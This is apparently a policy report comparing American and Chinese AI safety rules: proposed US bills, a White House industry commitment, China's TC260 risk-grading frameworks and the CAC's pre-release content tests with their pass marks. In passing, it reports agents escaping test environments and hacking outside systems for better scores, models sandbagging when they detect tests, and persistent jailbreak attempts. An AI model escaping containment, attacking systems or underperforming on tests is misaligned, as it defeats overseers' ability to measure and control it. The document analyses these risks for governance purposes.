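SAFE is the only one of the three that deals directly with the speed of development. It would let CAISI require a company to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

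A limit on inputs such as compute is fairly easy to measure, but a limit on growth in capabilities needs a scale. CAISI's combined ability score could serve as a rough one. If the limit were 200 points a year, a company's best model could roughly triple its odds of succeeding at a given task in that time. But hacking makes up only a fifth of the score, so a company could stay under the limit while its model quickly improved at hacking.

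The draft's worst weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If developers kept releasing models at the pace of early 2026, they would release 36 more before the testing regime began.

Unlike the other three, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit superintelligent AI and also systems with listed "precursor" traits. A list of traits can work as a threshold only if there is a test for each trait and a rule for borderline results.

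The bills will also lapse if this Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which may help, since SAFE has one Republican backer and the other two bills formally have none. But President Trump still opposes federal AI legislation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

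### The White House commitment of September 2026

Trump's alternative is a two-party promise between the White House and the industry. On 29 September 2026 he signed the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities* with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. He called it "morally binding". It has four layers, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

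1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not hack systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
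4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

The document sets no threshold. It provides for an outside tester, which neither state law requires, but the tester only has to check that the company's controls work "as intended", meaning as the company intended. If a company's control is a weak biology quiz, the company meets the third layer once an auditor confirms that staff ran the quiz correctly and recorded the score. The words "or evaluator" would allow an outsider to test the model itself, but the commitment does not require it.

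The company also doesn't have to show the result to anyone outside, and Görgen points out that no public authority receives the audit reports. Trump defended self-policing by telling reporters that the models were too complex for outsiders to examine easily. CAISI's 40 evaluations suggest that outsiders can examine them when developers give them access.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told them that the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the country should put so much faith in self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. The accord leaves open the possibility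 that its steps will later become law.

It also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed a timetable with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

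The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will also start before the companies have to settle the minimum standards for the audits, which are due a month after the hiring deadline. The "key areas" that the controls must monitor were not yet fully defined when the companies agreed on the dates, IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reported.

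## Does China's official risk grading contain measurable thresholds?

In 2024 TC260 proposed a compute threshold for AI systems but did not specify the amount. It has since turned to five risk levels with names such as "major". A draft standard from July 2026 sets out steps for choosing a level, but two careful graders could follow them and still choose different levels. None of these documents binds a company by itself.

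### The compute threshold with no figure

Version 1.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework (September 2024) recommended that the authorities register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold", and systems in particular industries. Registered systems would need safety protection at every stage from design to maintenance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls version 1.0 a "toolbox" rather than a new hard law, so no agency had to set up the registry.

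The grading gives no figure, and what it would measure is also unclear. "Computing capacity" could mean the number of operations used in training, as in Biden's order, or the speed of the machines that run the system. The Chinese word for "reasoning", 推理, is also the engineers' word for inference, which means running a trained model. An official would need a test to apply a threshold on reasoning, but could count chips to apply one on inference.

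If TC260 meant training operations, the figure would decide whether any Chinese developer had to register. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A threshold of 10^25, above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, would not have covered it, but a threshold of 10^24 would have. The lower threshold would also have covered a 15-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on one data-centre chip, if it were trained on the same amount of text.

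Registration by industry does not require a compute threshold, because a regulator can list the industries. Most of TC260's later work on grading has started from where people use an AI system. China's separate compulsory tests before release do not depend on the compute threshold either.

### Five levels in version 2.0

TC260 added five risk levels to its framework in September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes the new version as a move from a static list of risks to managing a system over its whole life. Graders choose a level based on the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use.

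Scale is the easiest of these to measure, because an official can ask how many people use the system. Chinese regulators have set user thresholds before. Since 2022, online platforms that hold personal data on more than one million users have had to apply for a cybersecurity review before listing abroad. The scenario is also fairly easy to establish, if someone has ranked the possible scenarios.

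Level of intelligence is much harder to measure. CAISI needed nine benchmarks and a statistical model to give DeepSeek V4 a score of 800, and a hospital regulator could learn very little from that score. Someone also has to decide how the three factors combine. For example, a system that sorts emergency patients in one village clinic has a sensitive scenario and a tiny scale, while a joke-writing app with 200 million users has a harmless scenario and a huge scale, and it is unclear which should get the higher level.

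TC260 may have had a good reason to leave such questions open. According to the Carnegie Endowment, each sector's regulators are meant to adapt the grading scheme. A banking regulator and a health regulator could reasonably choose different cut-offs. The Carnegie Endowment also highlights TC260's call for an AI safety assessment system and says the science of measuring these risks is still immature, in China as elsewhere.

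Leaving the cut-offs to each sector works less well for the severe dangers that both countries name. If a general-purpose chatbot can help someone make a pathogen, it is not obvious which sector's regulator should decide how much help is too much. The CAC supervises chatbots, but the health ministry is the one with expertise in pathogens.

### What version 3.0 adds

The drafters of the September 2026 version included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, Xinhua reported.

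The new version gives much more attention to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. TC260 warns that an agent might misuse its permissions, misunderstand its goal, call a tool an attacker has tampered with, or act on false memories someone has planted. It covers robots and other AI with a physical body separately.

On cyberattacks, TC260 distinguishes a person who uses AI to attack from an agent that attacks on its own. In the second case, the agent has a legitimate task, breaks the rules to complete it, forms the intention to attack without being told to, and breaks into a system. TC260 thinks this could cause large incidents with no warning. It also relays reports of models that escaped a test environment and broke into outside systems to get better test scores. These reports closely resemble the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

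TC260 adds that such behaviour casts doubt on safety tests. In any grading scheme that counts a system's level of intelligence, a model that deliberately underperforms when it detects a test could be assigned too low a level.

In the preface, TC260 also sees signs that AI is starting to improve itself recursively and at an accelerating pace, and asks whether the speed and direction of this improvement will exceed what people can foresee and control. The preface recommends "attention and vigilance" but does not specify what pace would be too fast. The American SAFE AI Act draft goes a little further by including limits on capability growth.

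As a principle, TC260 calls for active research into shared guidelines on catastrophic AI risks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) quotes this call, which shows that TC260 made it before version 3.0. The paper classes damage of at least billions of dollars as catastrophic, and describes this as consistent with the most severe tier in China's national disaster relief plan and with the definition in California's SB 53. Officials who wanted a harm threshold that both countries would recognise could start with that figure.

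Version 3.0 still grades by scenario, intelligence and scale, and then matches the safety measures to the level. The Chinese list of factors ends with 等 ("and so on"), so a grader could consider others, including compute. In the Chinese text, the appendix on grading principles is three pages long, and the one on managing the risks of agents is nine.

The risks to be graded range from invented facts and biased training data to foreign export controls, which TC260 counts as a threat to the supply of chips and software. A single scale therefore has to cover both a chatbot that makes up a quotation and an agent that attacks a power station.

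Some of the new limits are bans on conduct, which need no scale because an inspector only has to establish whether someone broke them. In an interview with Wen Yuheng on 华侨网, the interviewer said that version 3.0 sets red lines prohibiting certain conduct when people download and use open-source models.

In a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, two officials from the organisations that helped draft version 3.0 explained how testing should work. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. The tests would change as the technology does. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's support centre said that China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of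 models' safeguards.

Li describes who should test, and Wang describes some of what they should test for. An inspector making a spot check would also need to know how bad a result must be to move a system from one risk level to the next.

### The draft grading standard of July 2026

TC260 tried to turn the levels into a procedure in a draft national standard on classifying and grading the security of AI applications, released on 15 July 2026. The committee had listed this subject among its priorities for the year, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The method has two stages, according to a summary by the business publication China Briefing.

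In the first stage, a developer or operator classifies the application by three attributes:

- its scenario, such as finance, healthcare or education;
- its task, such as generating content, supporting a decision or controlling something autonomously;
- its intelligence, meaning how capable and autonomous it is.

In the second stage, the developer or operator estimates how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. The five levels are low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. The whole application is graded at the highest level that any of its risks reaches.

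Scale of use is the easiest factor to count, but it is not one of the three attributes in the first stage. It could still matter in the second stage, because a failure that reaches more people is usually more severe.

The draft also grades applications rather than models, so the same model could be "low" inside a translation app and "major" inside a hospital's drug-dispensing system. That makes sense for most everyday harm, which depends on what people connect the model to, but it works poorly for the misuse of open-weight models. Once Moonshot or Z.ai publishes a model's weights, an attacker can build a hacking tool from them and is very unlikely to submit it for grading. The American processes described earlier have other faults, but they assess the model before its release.

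None of the five domains is named after weapons or loss of control, so a grader would have to place these dangers under a broader heading. For example, the grader could put help with a biological weapon under the physical world and an agent that resists shutdown under cyber systems.

China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027. The year is probably a mistake, because that would leave an unusually long 14 months for comments, while 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the release. If the deadline was in 2026, TC260 could already be revising the text.

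### Grading an agent that controls a power grid

A hypothetical AI agent balances electricity supply and demand for a provincial grid company. It has access to the control software and can disconnect power lines without anyone's approval.

Classification is easy. The scenario is electricity supply, the task is autonomous control, and the agent is highly autonomous. The grader then goes through the five domains. The entries below are invented too, and they show one plausible set of judgements:

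| Domain | What could go wrong | Probability | Severity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | An attacker steals the agent's credentials and disconnects lines | Low | Very high | Major |
| Information | The agent leaks plans of the control network | Medium | Medium | Relatively serious |
| Physical world | The agent misreads a sensor and blacks out a city in winter | Low | Extreme | Extraordinarily major |
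| Cognition and derivative risks | Staff forget how to run the grid by hand | High | Low | General |
| Ethics | The agent always cuts off poorer districts first | Low | Medium | General |

The winter blackout raises the agent's grade to "extraordinarily major". If the draft averaged the domains, with levels numbered from one to five, the agent would score 3.2 and be graded "relatively serious". Letting the highest level set the grade is a strength of the method, and CAISI's combined score lacks this protection.

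But the rule also makes the final level depend on a single estimate, here the probability of the blackout. Suppose a blackout would cost 10 billion yuan, or about $1.4 billion. One grader expects the agent to cause one every 10,000 years, for an expected damage of 1 million yuan a year. Another expects one every 50 years, or 200 million yuan a year. Both could honestly write "low" in the probability column. Or the first grader could rate one blackout in 10,000 years as only "relatively serious". The stolen credentials would then set the level, and the agent would drop to "major".

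To be 95% confident that the agent causes a blackout less than once in 10,000 years, the company would have to run it for about 30,000 simulated years without one. Showing that the rate is below once in 50 years would take only about 150. A computer may be able to simulate either period, but the test would cover only the faults that someone thought to include. The risk from the stolen credentials is even harder to test, because the probability depends on who wants to attack the grid and how skilled they are.

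Severity is easier to put in numbers, and China has done so for other dangers. A State Council regulation of 2007 sorts workplace accidents into four classes whose names, in translation, match the top four levels of the draft:

| Class of accident | Deaths | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| General | Fewer than 3 | Under 10 million yuan |
| Relatively serious | 3 to 9 | 10 million to 50 million yuan |
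| Major | 10 to 29 | 50 million to 100 million yuan |
| Extraordinarily major | 30 or more | 100 million yuan or more |

An accident belongs in a class if it meets either condition, and the regulation also counts serious injuries. If TC260 borrowed these figures, the severity of the blackout would be beyond dispute, because it costs a hundred times the minimum for the top class. TC260 would still need figures for probability, because the regulation deals with accidents that have already happened.

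TC260's September 2025 guidelines on AI emergency response likewise grade incidents after they happen. They mention the dangers of frontier models only briefly, according to AI Safety in China.

### From yardstick to binding rule

| Document | How it sorts AI systems | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0 (September 2024) | Registration by industry, or above an unstated threshold of computing and reasoning capacity | Guidance |
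| Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Five levels, from scenario, intelligence and scale | Guidance |
| Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Levels from the same factors, with measures to match | Guidance |
| Draft grading standard (July 2026) | Five levels, from probability and severity | None yet; probably a recommended standard when final |

Wen, who called the framework a yardstick for regulators, also says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that companies have a commercial incentive to follow the guidance because doing so will earn their users' trust.

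Events since 2025 partly support the idea that such guidance becomes more binding over time. Sheehan and Singer expected TC260 to move quickly from guidance to standards, and the draft came out ten months after version 2.0. China Briefing expects the final standard to be a recommended one, which regulators could still use when they enforce binding laws. Fines under those laws for mishandling personal data go up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

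China Briefing also suggests that state-owned companies may start asking for the standard in their tenders before any law requires it. American critics of the NSA process have a similar worry. Later rules could require stricter registration, assessment or even licensing at the higher levels.

The legislature has moved more slowly. It dropped a comprehensive AI law from its 2025 agenda. Its revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but, according to AI Safety in China, no new legal requirements. A company currently breaks no law by grading its system wrongly.

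But suppose a future rule required government approval for every application graded "major" or above. The grid company would be grading its own agent, and would have a strong reason to find it only "relatively serious". If an inspector disagreed and the standard defined "major" as, say, an expected loss of more than 100 million yuan a year, the two could argue about the evidence, and an independent laboratory could check the figures. If the standard gave only the word "major", the inspector's opinion would prevail because of the inspector's position. Another inspector could be more lenient with a company that the local government wanted to protect.

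Thresholds would need frequent revision, but that is a weak reason to leave officials this freedom. Wen argues for adjusting safety measures continually as people discover how risky an innovation is, and a fixed number can't do that. A threshold written for the chatbots of 2024 might well have missed the agents of 2026. TC260 already issues a new framework every September and could update a table of thresholds at the same time.

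Politics may explain the gaps better. A participant in a May 2026 discussion on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that China's government had moved AI safety much higher on its agenda but had not made up its mind. A government in that position can easily name dangers and levels, but a numerical threshold would commit it to act when a Chinese company's model crossed it.

Some Chinese researchers want more precision. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, 翁 (2025) cites the Chernobyl disaster as a warning and calls for institutions built around safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. 翁 was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, so the article is a sign of interest there but not of policy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes the voluntary red lines, and yellow lines for early warning, that the Shanghai AI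 Laboratory has set for its own tests.

贾, 张 and colleagues (2026) found in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* that existing schemes for grading language models were fragmented. They propose a quantitative method in which an AI system and human experts analyse real incidents together and rate the risks. The method adapts DREAD, which Microsoft engineers devised to rank software flaws by damage, reproducibility, ease of exploitation, number of affected users and ease of discovery. They use the ratings to sort risks into high, medium and low.

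Requiring all graders to answer the same questions would make them more consistent, but a damage rating of seven out of ten would still be the grader's opinion. A method based on real incidents also has little data on biological weapons or loss of control, where a government wants to act before the first disaster.

Chinese officials are preparing safety standards that run from development to deployment, and legislation that would cover computing power, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). The legislation would be an obvious place to set the figure that TC260 left out in 2024, but the November reports on these plans included no numbers or dates.

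## What must Chinese developers test before release, and who checks?

China's risk grading sets no numerical thresholds, but a separate, older set of rules does. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China generally has to assess the service's safety and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Under the standard for that assessment, at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable, and the company may test its own model. No US federal rule requires anything similar for general-purpose models. But the Chinese test covers content such as subversion, pornography and discrimination, and doesn't have to include any questions on weapons, hacking or loss of control.

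### Which services have to file

The duty comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, departmental rules that the CAC and six other central government agencies issued in July 2023. The rules cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the mainland public, including through a programming interface that other companies' software connects to.

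Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define this phrase or set a minimum number of users. A chatbot that anyone can ask about a protest or a party congress plausibly qualifies, while a tool that only removes the background from photographs is less likely to.

The company applies through the CAC's local office, and the national CAC completes the filing. The process is lighter for apps that only call an already filed model, and their makers register them with the local office. Apps already on the market must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number.

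By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications, according to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the CAC. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 filings and 435 registrations for the end of 2025, so filings grew by about 50 a month. Companies filed 133 services in September and October, including three that run on phones and one designed for human-like conversation.

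CAISI, by comparison, had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026. The Chinese system covers far more products, but with more than two new filings a day, officials are unlikely to study each one as closely as the American and British testers studied Kimi K3.

### What happens if the CAC is not satisfied

The Measures set out no procedure or grounds for refusing a filing, no deadline for a decision and no appeal. On paper, a company that files is simply informing the regulator. Filing is separate from a permit, which Article 23 requires only where another law does.

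The Measures are also vague about when companies must file. Article 17 does not state that they must do so before launch, and it refers to the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which require filing within ten working days after a service starts.

In practice, the filing process has been stricter and works much like a licence. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials in the CAC's local offices were testing models from companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot with batches of questions as part of a mandatory review. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that the process took months.

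A company that breaks the Measures faces penalties under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws don't cover the violation, regulators can issue a warning or order the company to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they must order it to suspend the service. For services offered from abroad, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking them.

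In a draft published on 3 July 2026, the CAC proposed revising the general regulation on internet information services, with comments due by 2 August. The draft would add a harsher penalty, under which serious offenders would be blacklisted and could lose the right to provide such services, as 金羊网's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) reports. It also includes a security assessment for services that can sway public opinion. This would put the assessment duty, which now rests on departmental rules, in a higher-ranking administrative regulation.

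### The pass marks

The Measures leave the content of the assessment to other documents. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003, supplied the numbers in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed. It is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and it took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it. The main figures are the same in both:

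| What the company checks | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of all the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
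| Questions it should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The company also keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week, and it updates the question banks every month.

The hand check covers a tiny share of the training data. If each item is a 1,000-token document, the 4,000 items contain 4 million tokens, or about one in every 3.7 million tokens used to train DeepSeek-V3. The software check covers far more, because a tenth of that training set is almost 1.5 trillion tokens. Under the 2025 standard, a company should check each type of data separately, so one that trains on text and images should check 4,000 items of each by hand.

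The requirement in the last row of the table prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. The bank of questions that the model is expected to answer must include at least 20 on each subject, including China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refused every question mentioning the Communist Party would fail.

These figures are less binding than they look. GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard, so its force comes from regulators' use of it in filings. Its 90% mark is in the main text, but the two refusal marks are in an appendix labelled "for reference". TC260-003 requires its pass marks, but its question-bank sizes are mostly recommendations, and missing a recommendation does not affect the overall verdict.

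Failing a requirement does not automatically end the process. Under TC260-003, a company whose model fails a provision with a score of 87% writes "does not conform" beside it, explains why, and describes how it will meet the requirement later. If the company meets other provisions, the overall conclusion is "partially met". The document does not require the regulator to reject such a report.

### What the questions are about

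An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which fall into five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets | 20 |
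| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, which leaves the company to choose the subjects of the other 870.

The list does not include weapons, malware or loss of control. TC260-003 mentioned them in a paragraph of general provisions, where TC260 told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks such as its use to "write malware or create biological or chemical weapons". The paragraph did not mention nuclear weapons, and TC260 provided no questions, sample or pass mark for any of the risks it listed there.

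The 2025 standard leaves out the paragraph. It adds regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and keeps an earlier requirement to monitor input for attempts to hijack the model. These measures protect the model from hackers but do not test its own ability to hack.

A diligent company could still test for weapons help. It could count a request for a nerve agent recipe as a question about terrorism, danger to national security or harm to someone's health. The list under socialist core values also ends with a catch-all for other content that laws prohibit, and an official could insist on weapons questions under that heading. The standard doesn't require the company or the official to do this, and a company could fill its terrorism questions with requests for propaganda.

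Z.ai's case suggests that experience with the content test doesn't necessarily make a developer strict about biology. Under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, the company helped draft TC260-003, yet its GLM-5.2 model was less guarded than American models in CAISI's biological test. CAISI tested the open-weight model, and Z.ai's public service in China may have extra filters, so the result doesn't prove that the service would fail or that officials missed anything.

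### One hundred failures in a thousand

A 90% pass mark on 1,000 sampled answers allows 100 unacceptable ones. If a company does put 40 questions about biological weapons in its bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of them. A model that gives full, working instructions in response to all 20 and answers every other question acceptably scores 98%. Even if all 40 happened to be in the sample, the model would score 96% and pass.

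The same thing can happen with the risks on the list. A risk with the minimum of 50 questions supplies about 25 of the 1,000, so a model could fail every question on three such risks and still score around 92.5%. The standard has no separate pass mark for each risk, so good answers on age discrimination can make up for bad ones on terrorism. In TC260's draft grading standard, by contrast, the worst risk sets the level.

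Tolerating some failures is reasonable for most unlawful content. The pass mark applies to the model's raw output, before the company filters it, and the test questions are chosen to provoke bad answers. Suppose people ask a chatbot 10 million questions a day, and one in 1,000 invites unlawful content. If the model fails on 10% of those, it produces 1,000 bad answers a day. If a filter catches 95% of them, 50 would reach users. Fifty defamatory or obscene answers do limited harm. Article 14 of the Measures also requires a company that finds such content to stop it, retrain the model and report to the authorities.

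A much higher pass mark would also be hard to apply. Careful graders will disagree about whether an answer harms the national image, and a company aiming for no failures would probably train its model to refuse anything political, which would make it fail the other test.

Help with weapons is different because one complete answer may be enough, and an attacker can keep asking. If each reworded request has an independent 10% chance of working, 22 attempts give a 90% chance that at least one works. The stricter 95% mark for refusals only raises the number of attempts to 45. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one version is more likely to refuse the next, but people who write jailbreaks look for the versions that work.

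A useful limit for weapons help would have to be far lower, and the test would have to be far larger. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 requests, testers need about 3,000 questions with no failures, which is more than the standard requires in the whole question bank.

Even a perfect score would measure only what the model will say, not whether its instructions work or what it could do for someone who had removed its refusal training. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 hacking tasks with no stated malicious purpose, the model refused none of them, a result that a bank of openly forbidden questions would probably have missed.

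### Who runs the tests

The company can run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it runs the assessment itself, TC260 requires at least three people to sign the report: the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the whole assessment, and the manager responsible for the part on legality. The legal representative may sign in two capacities. The signatures show officials whom to hold responsible for a false report.

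In an in-house test, the company writes the questions, decides what counts as a failure, draws the sample and marks the answers. This gives it many ways to improve its result without lying. Suppose 89% of a model's answers are acceptable, just below the 90% pass mark. On a random sample of 1,000 questions from a very large bank, the model has about a one-in-six chance of passing. Neither text limits how often a company may draw a new sample, and with five independent draws the chance of at least one pass rises to about 60%.

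Officials can check this work under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, which requires companies to cooperate with inspections and explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms. The 2025 standard also gives outside assessors a procedure for sampling records, interviewing staff and entering questions into the service. For every item, the assessor compares the findings with a list of expected results and marks the company compliant or non-compliant. The tests that the Financial Times described went further, because officials did not have to rely on the company's questions.

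This is more outside checking than California's SB 53 provides, since SB 53 doesn't require an official to try the model. But the CAC mainly supervises online content, and its questions in 2024 were largely about politics. An official who can recognise a forbidden remark about Xi Jinping may not know whether a laboratory procedure would produce a dangerous virus.

Testing also depends on the company after the first filing. Both texts call for a new in-house assessment after "important" updates, but neither defines "important". A developer that trains a filed chatbot to use hacking tools would have to decide for itself whether the change was important.

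CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the 2025 standard, doubts that the standard's stricter parts can be enforced, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### Models the public never uses

Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A company could train a model to find software flaws and give it to 500 of its own engineers without filing anything, however capable the model was. The exemption protects ordinary research, which would be much slower if every experimental model needed a filing. It makes sense for content, because a model the public cannot use cannot sway public opinion.

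Tying tests to public launch makes less sense for loss of control. A model can break out of a test environment during development, as one of OpenAI's agents did before it hacked Hugging Face. A Chinese test at launch would come too late for such an incident. SB 53 is slightly better here because its reporting duties also cover internal use.

The Measures do not make clear whether they cover the release of open-weight models. They regulate "services", and a developer that only uploads weights to a download site may not be providing one. In practice, the large Chinese developers also run chatbots at home, so they have to file a service built on some version of the model. The assessment still does not cover copies that other people have altered. The Measures also do not apply to a company that serves only customers abroad, since they protect the public in mainland China.

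TC260-003 gave model developers another reason to file by instructing companies that built services on someone else's foundation model to use one already on the CAC's list. The 2025 standard does not repeat that instruction, but only apps that call a filed model can still use the lighter registration route.

### The amended Cybersecurity Law and the rules of 2026

China's legislature first added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in an amendment of 28 October 2025, in force since 1 January 2026, as Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) reports. Under the new Article 20, quoted in English by the University of Hong Kong (HKU), the state supports AI research and computing infrastructure and "strengthens risk monitoring, assessment, and security supervision". The article assigns this work to the government and provides a firm legal basis for later rules, but it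 sets no tests or thresholds for developers. HKU expects requirements for AI safety assessments to follow.

The nearest thing to a compulsory test for agents comes from a notice the industry ministry issued on 6 November 2026. It covers phones, tablets and wearable devices with a preinstalled agent, Xinhua reported. These devices need a network access licence, and testing for the licence must now include the agent. 每经网's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) lists the requirements. Manufacturers must verify that the agent and the device work together under the relevant standards, assess the risk of fraud, and have the device's anti-fraud abilities evaluated in advance. If a device changes significantly, they must report the change to the ministry and have the device tested as required. Updates sent to devices already in use need a plan and an expert evaluation.

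A phone must pass this check before sale to get a network access licence, and the check covers AI systems that can act as well as talk. But it addresses the risk of an agent helping to defraud its owner. It does not cover an agent that attacks power stations from a data centre, because that agent needs no such licence.

The CAC also has new rules for one type of product, AI services that imitate human conversation and companionship. The law firm Han Kun treats them as the latest step in a system that began with recommendation algorithms in 2022 (Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026)). The CAC's count of 1,245 includes the service of this type that completed its filing in the autumn.

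Agents in general are covered only by a promise. On 4 November, a research institute under the industry ministry led 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, in releasing a "self-discipline convention". Its eight measures include better defences against malicious exploits and mechanisms for verifying agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). The measures are general aims with no pass mark.

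China has no binding rule for frontier models as a class. That could change, because officials are preparing safety standards that would apply from the development stage, which Article 2 now exempts. Reports collected by AiSeek link these standards to the fear that AI could escape human control.

### Does the United States have an equivalent?

The United States has no mandatory federal check on general-purpose models before release, since CAISI's tests and the NSA's process are both voluntary. Some sectors have stricter rules. For example, the Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices that contain AI before companies can sell them.

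Congress could not copy the Chinese test, because much of the content it forbids, such as content that harms the national image, is lawful speech in the United States. A federal requirement that models pass such a test would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. Requiring a test for help with biological weapons would raise far fewer First Amendment problems, so the Constitution only partly explains the difference between the two countries' testing requirements.

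China therefore requires numeric tests before release, with two qualifications. The binding rules require an assessment, but the numbers come from a recommended standard that regulators use. The requirement to pass before launch rests more on the CAC's practice than on the wording of Article 17. Subject to these qualifications, the filing system has all five parts of a usable rule, including a regulator that decides and can suspend a service, while no American arrangement for severe risks has all five.

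China could use the same system for more serious dangers, since it already has local offices, a report format and filings from more than a thousand companies. The easiest change would be to add help with weapons as a thirty-second risk, with 50 questions. That would achieve little, because the 90% pass mark applies to all the risks pooled together, so a model could do badly on the weapons questions and still pass. The CAC would need a separate limit for that risk, tests with the safeguards removed, and assessors who understand pathogens. It would also have to cover models before anyone offers them to the public.

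## Who in China tests for weapons, cyberattack and loss-of-control risks?

Several Chinese laboratories run the kinds of tests that the CAC's filing system leaves out. They have measured how well models hack and studied whether models deceive people or copy themselves. But none of these laboratories can make a company submit a model, and Chinese developers rarely publish their own severe-risk tests.

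### The testing bodies and their powers

| Body | What it is | What it does about severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Research network launched in February 2025 | Acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Research institute with government backing | Tests Chinese and American models and publishes the results |
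| Concordia AI | Independent social enterprise | Co-writes risk frameworks and tracks the risks of new models |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Research academy under the industry ministry | Runs an industry alliance that collects voluntary promises |
| National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre | Research centre under the industry ministry | Is building a benchmark, mainly for other risks |
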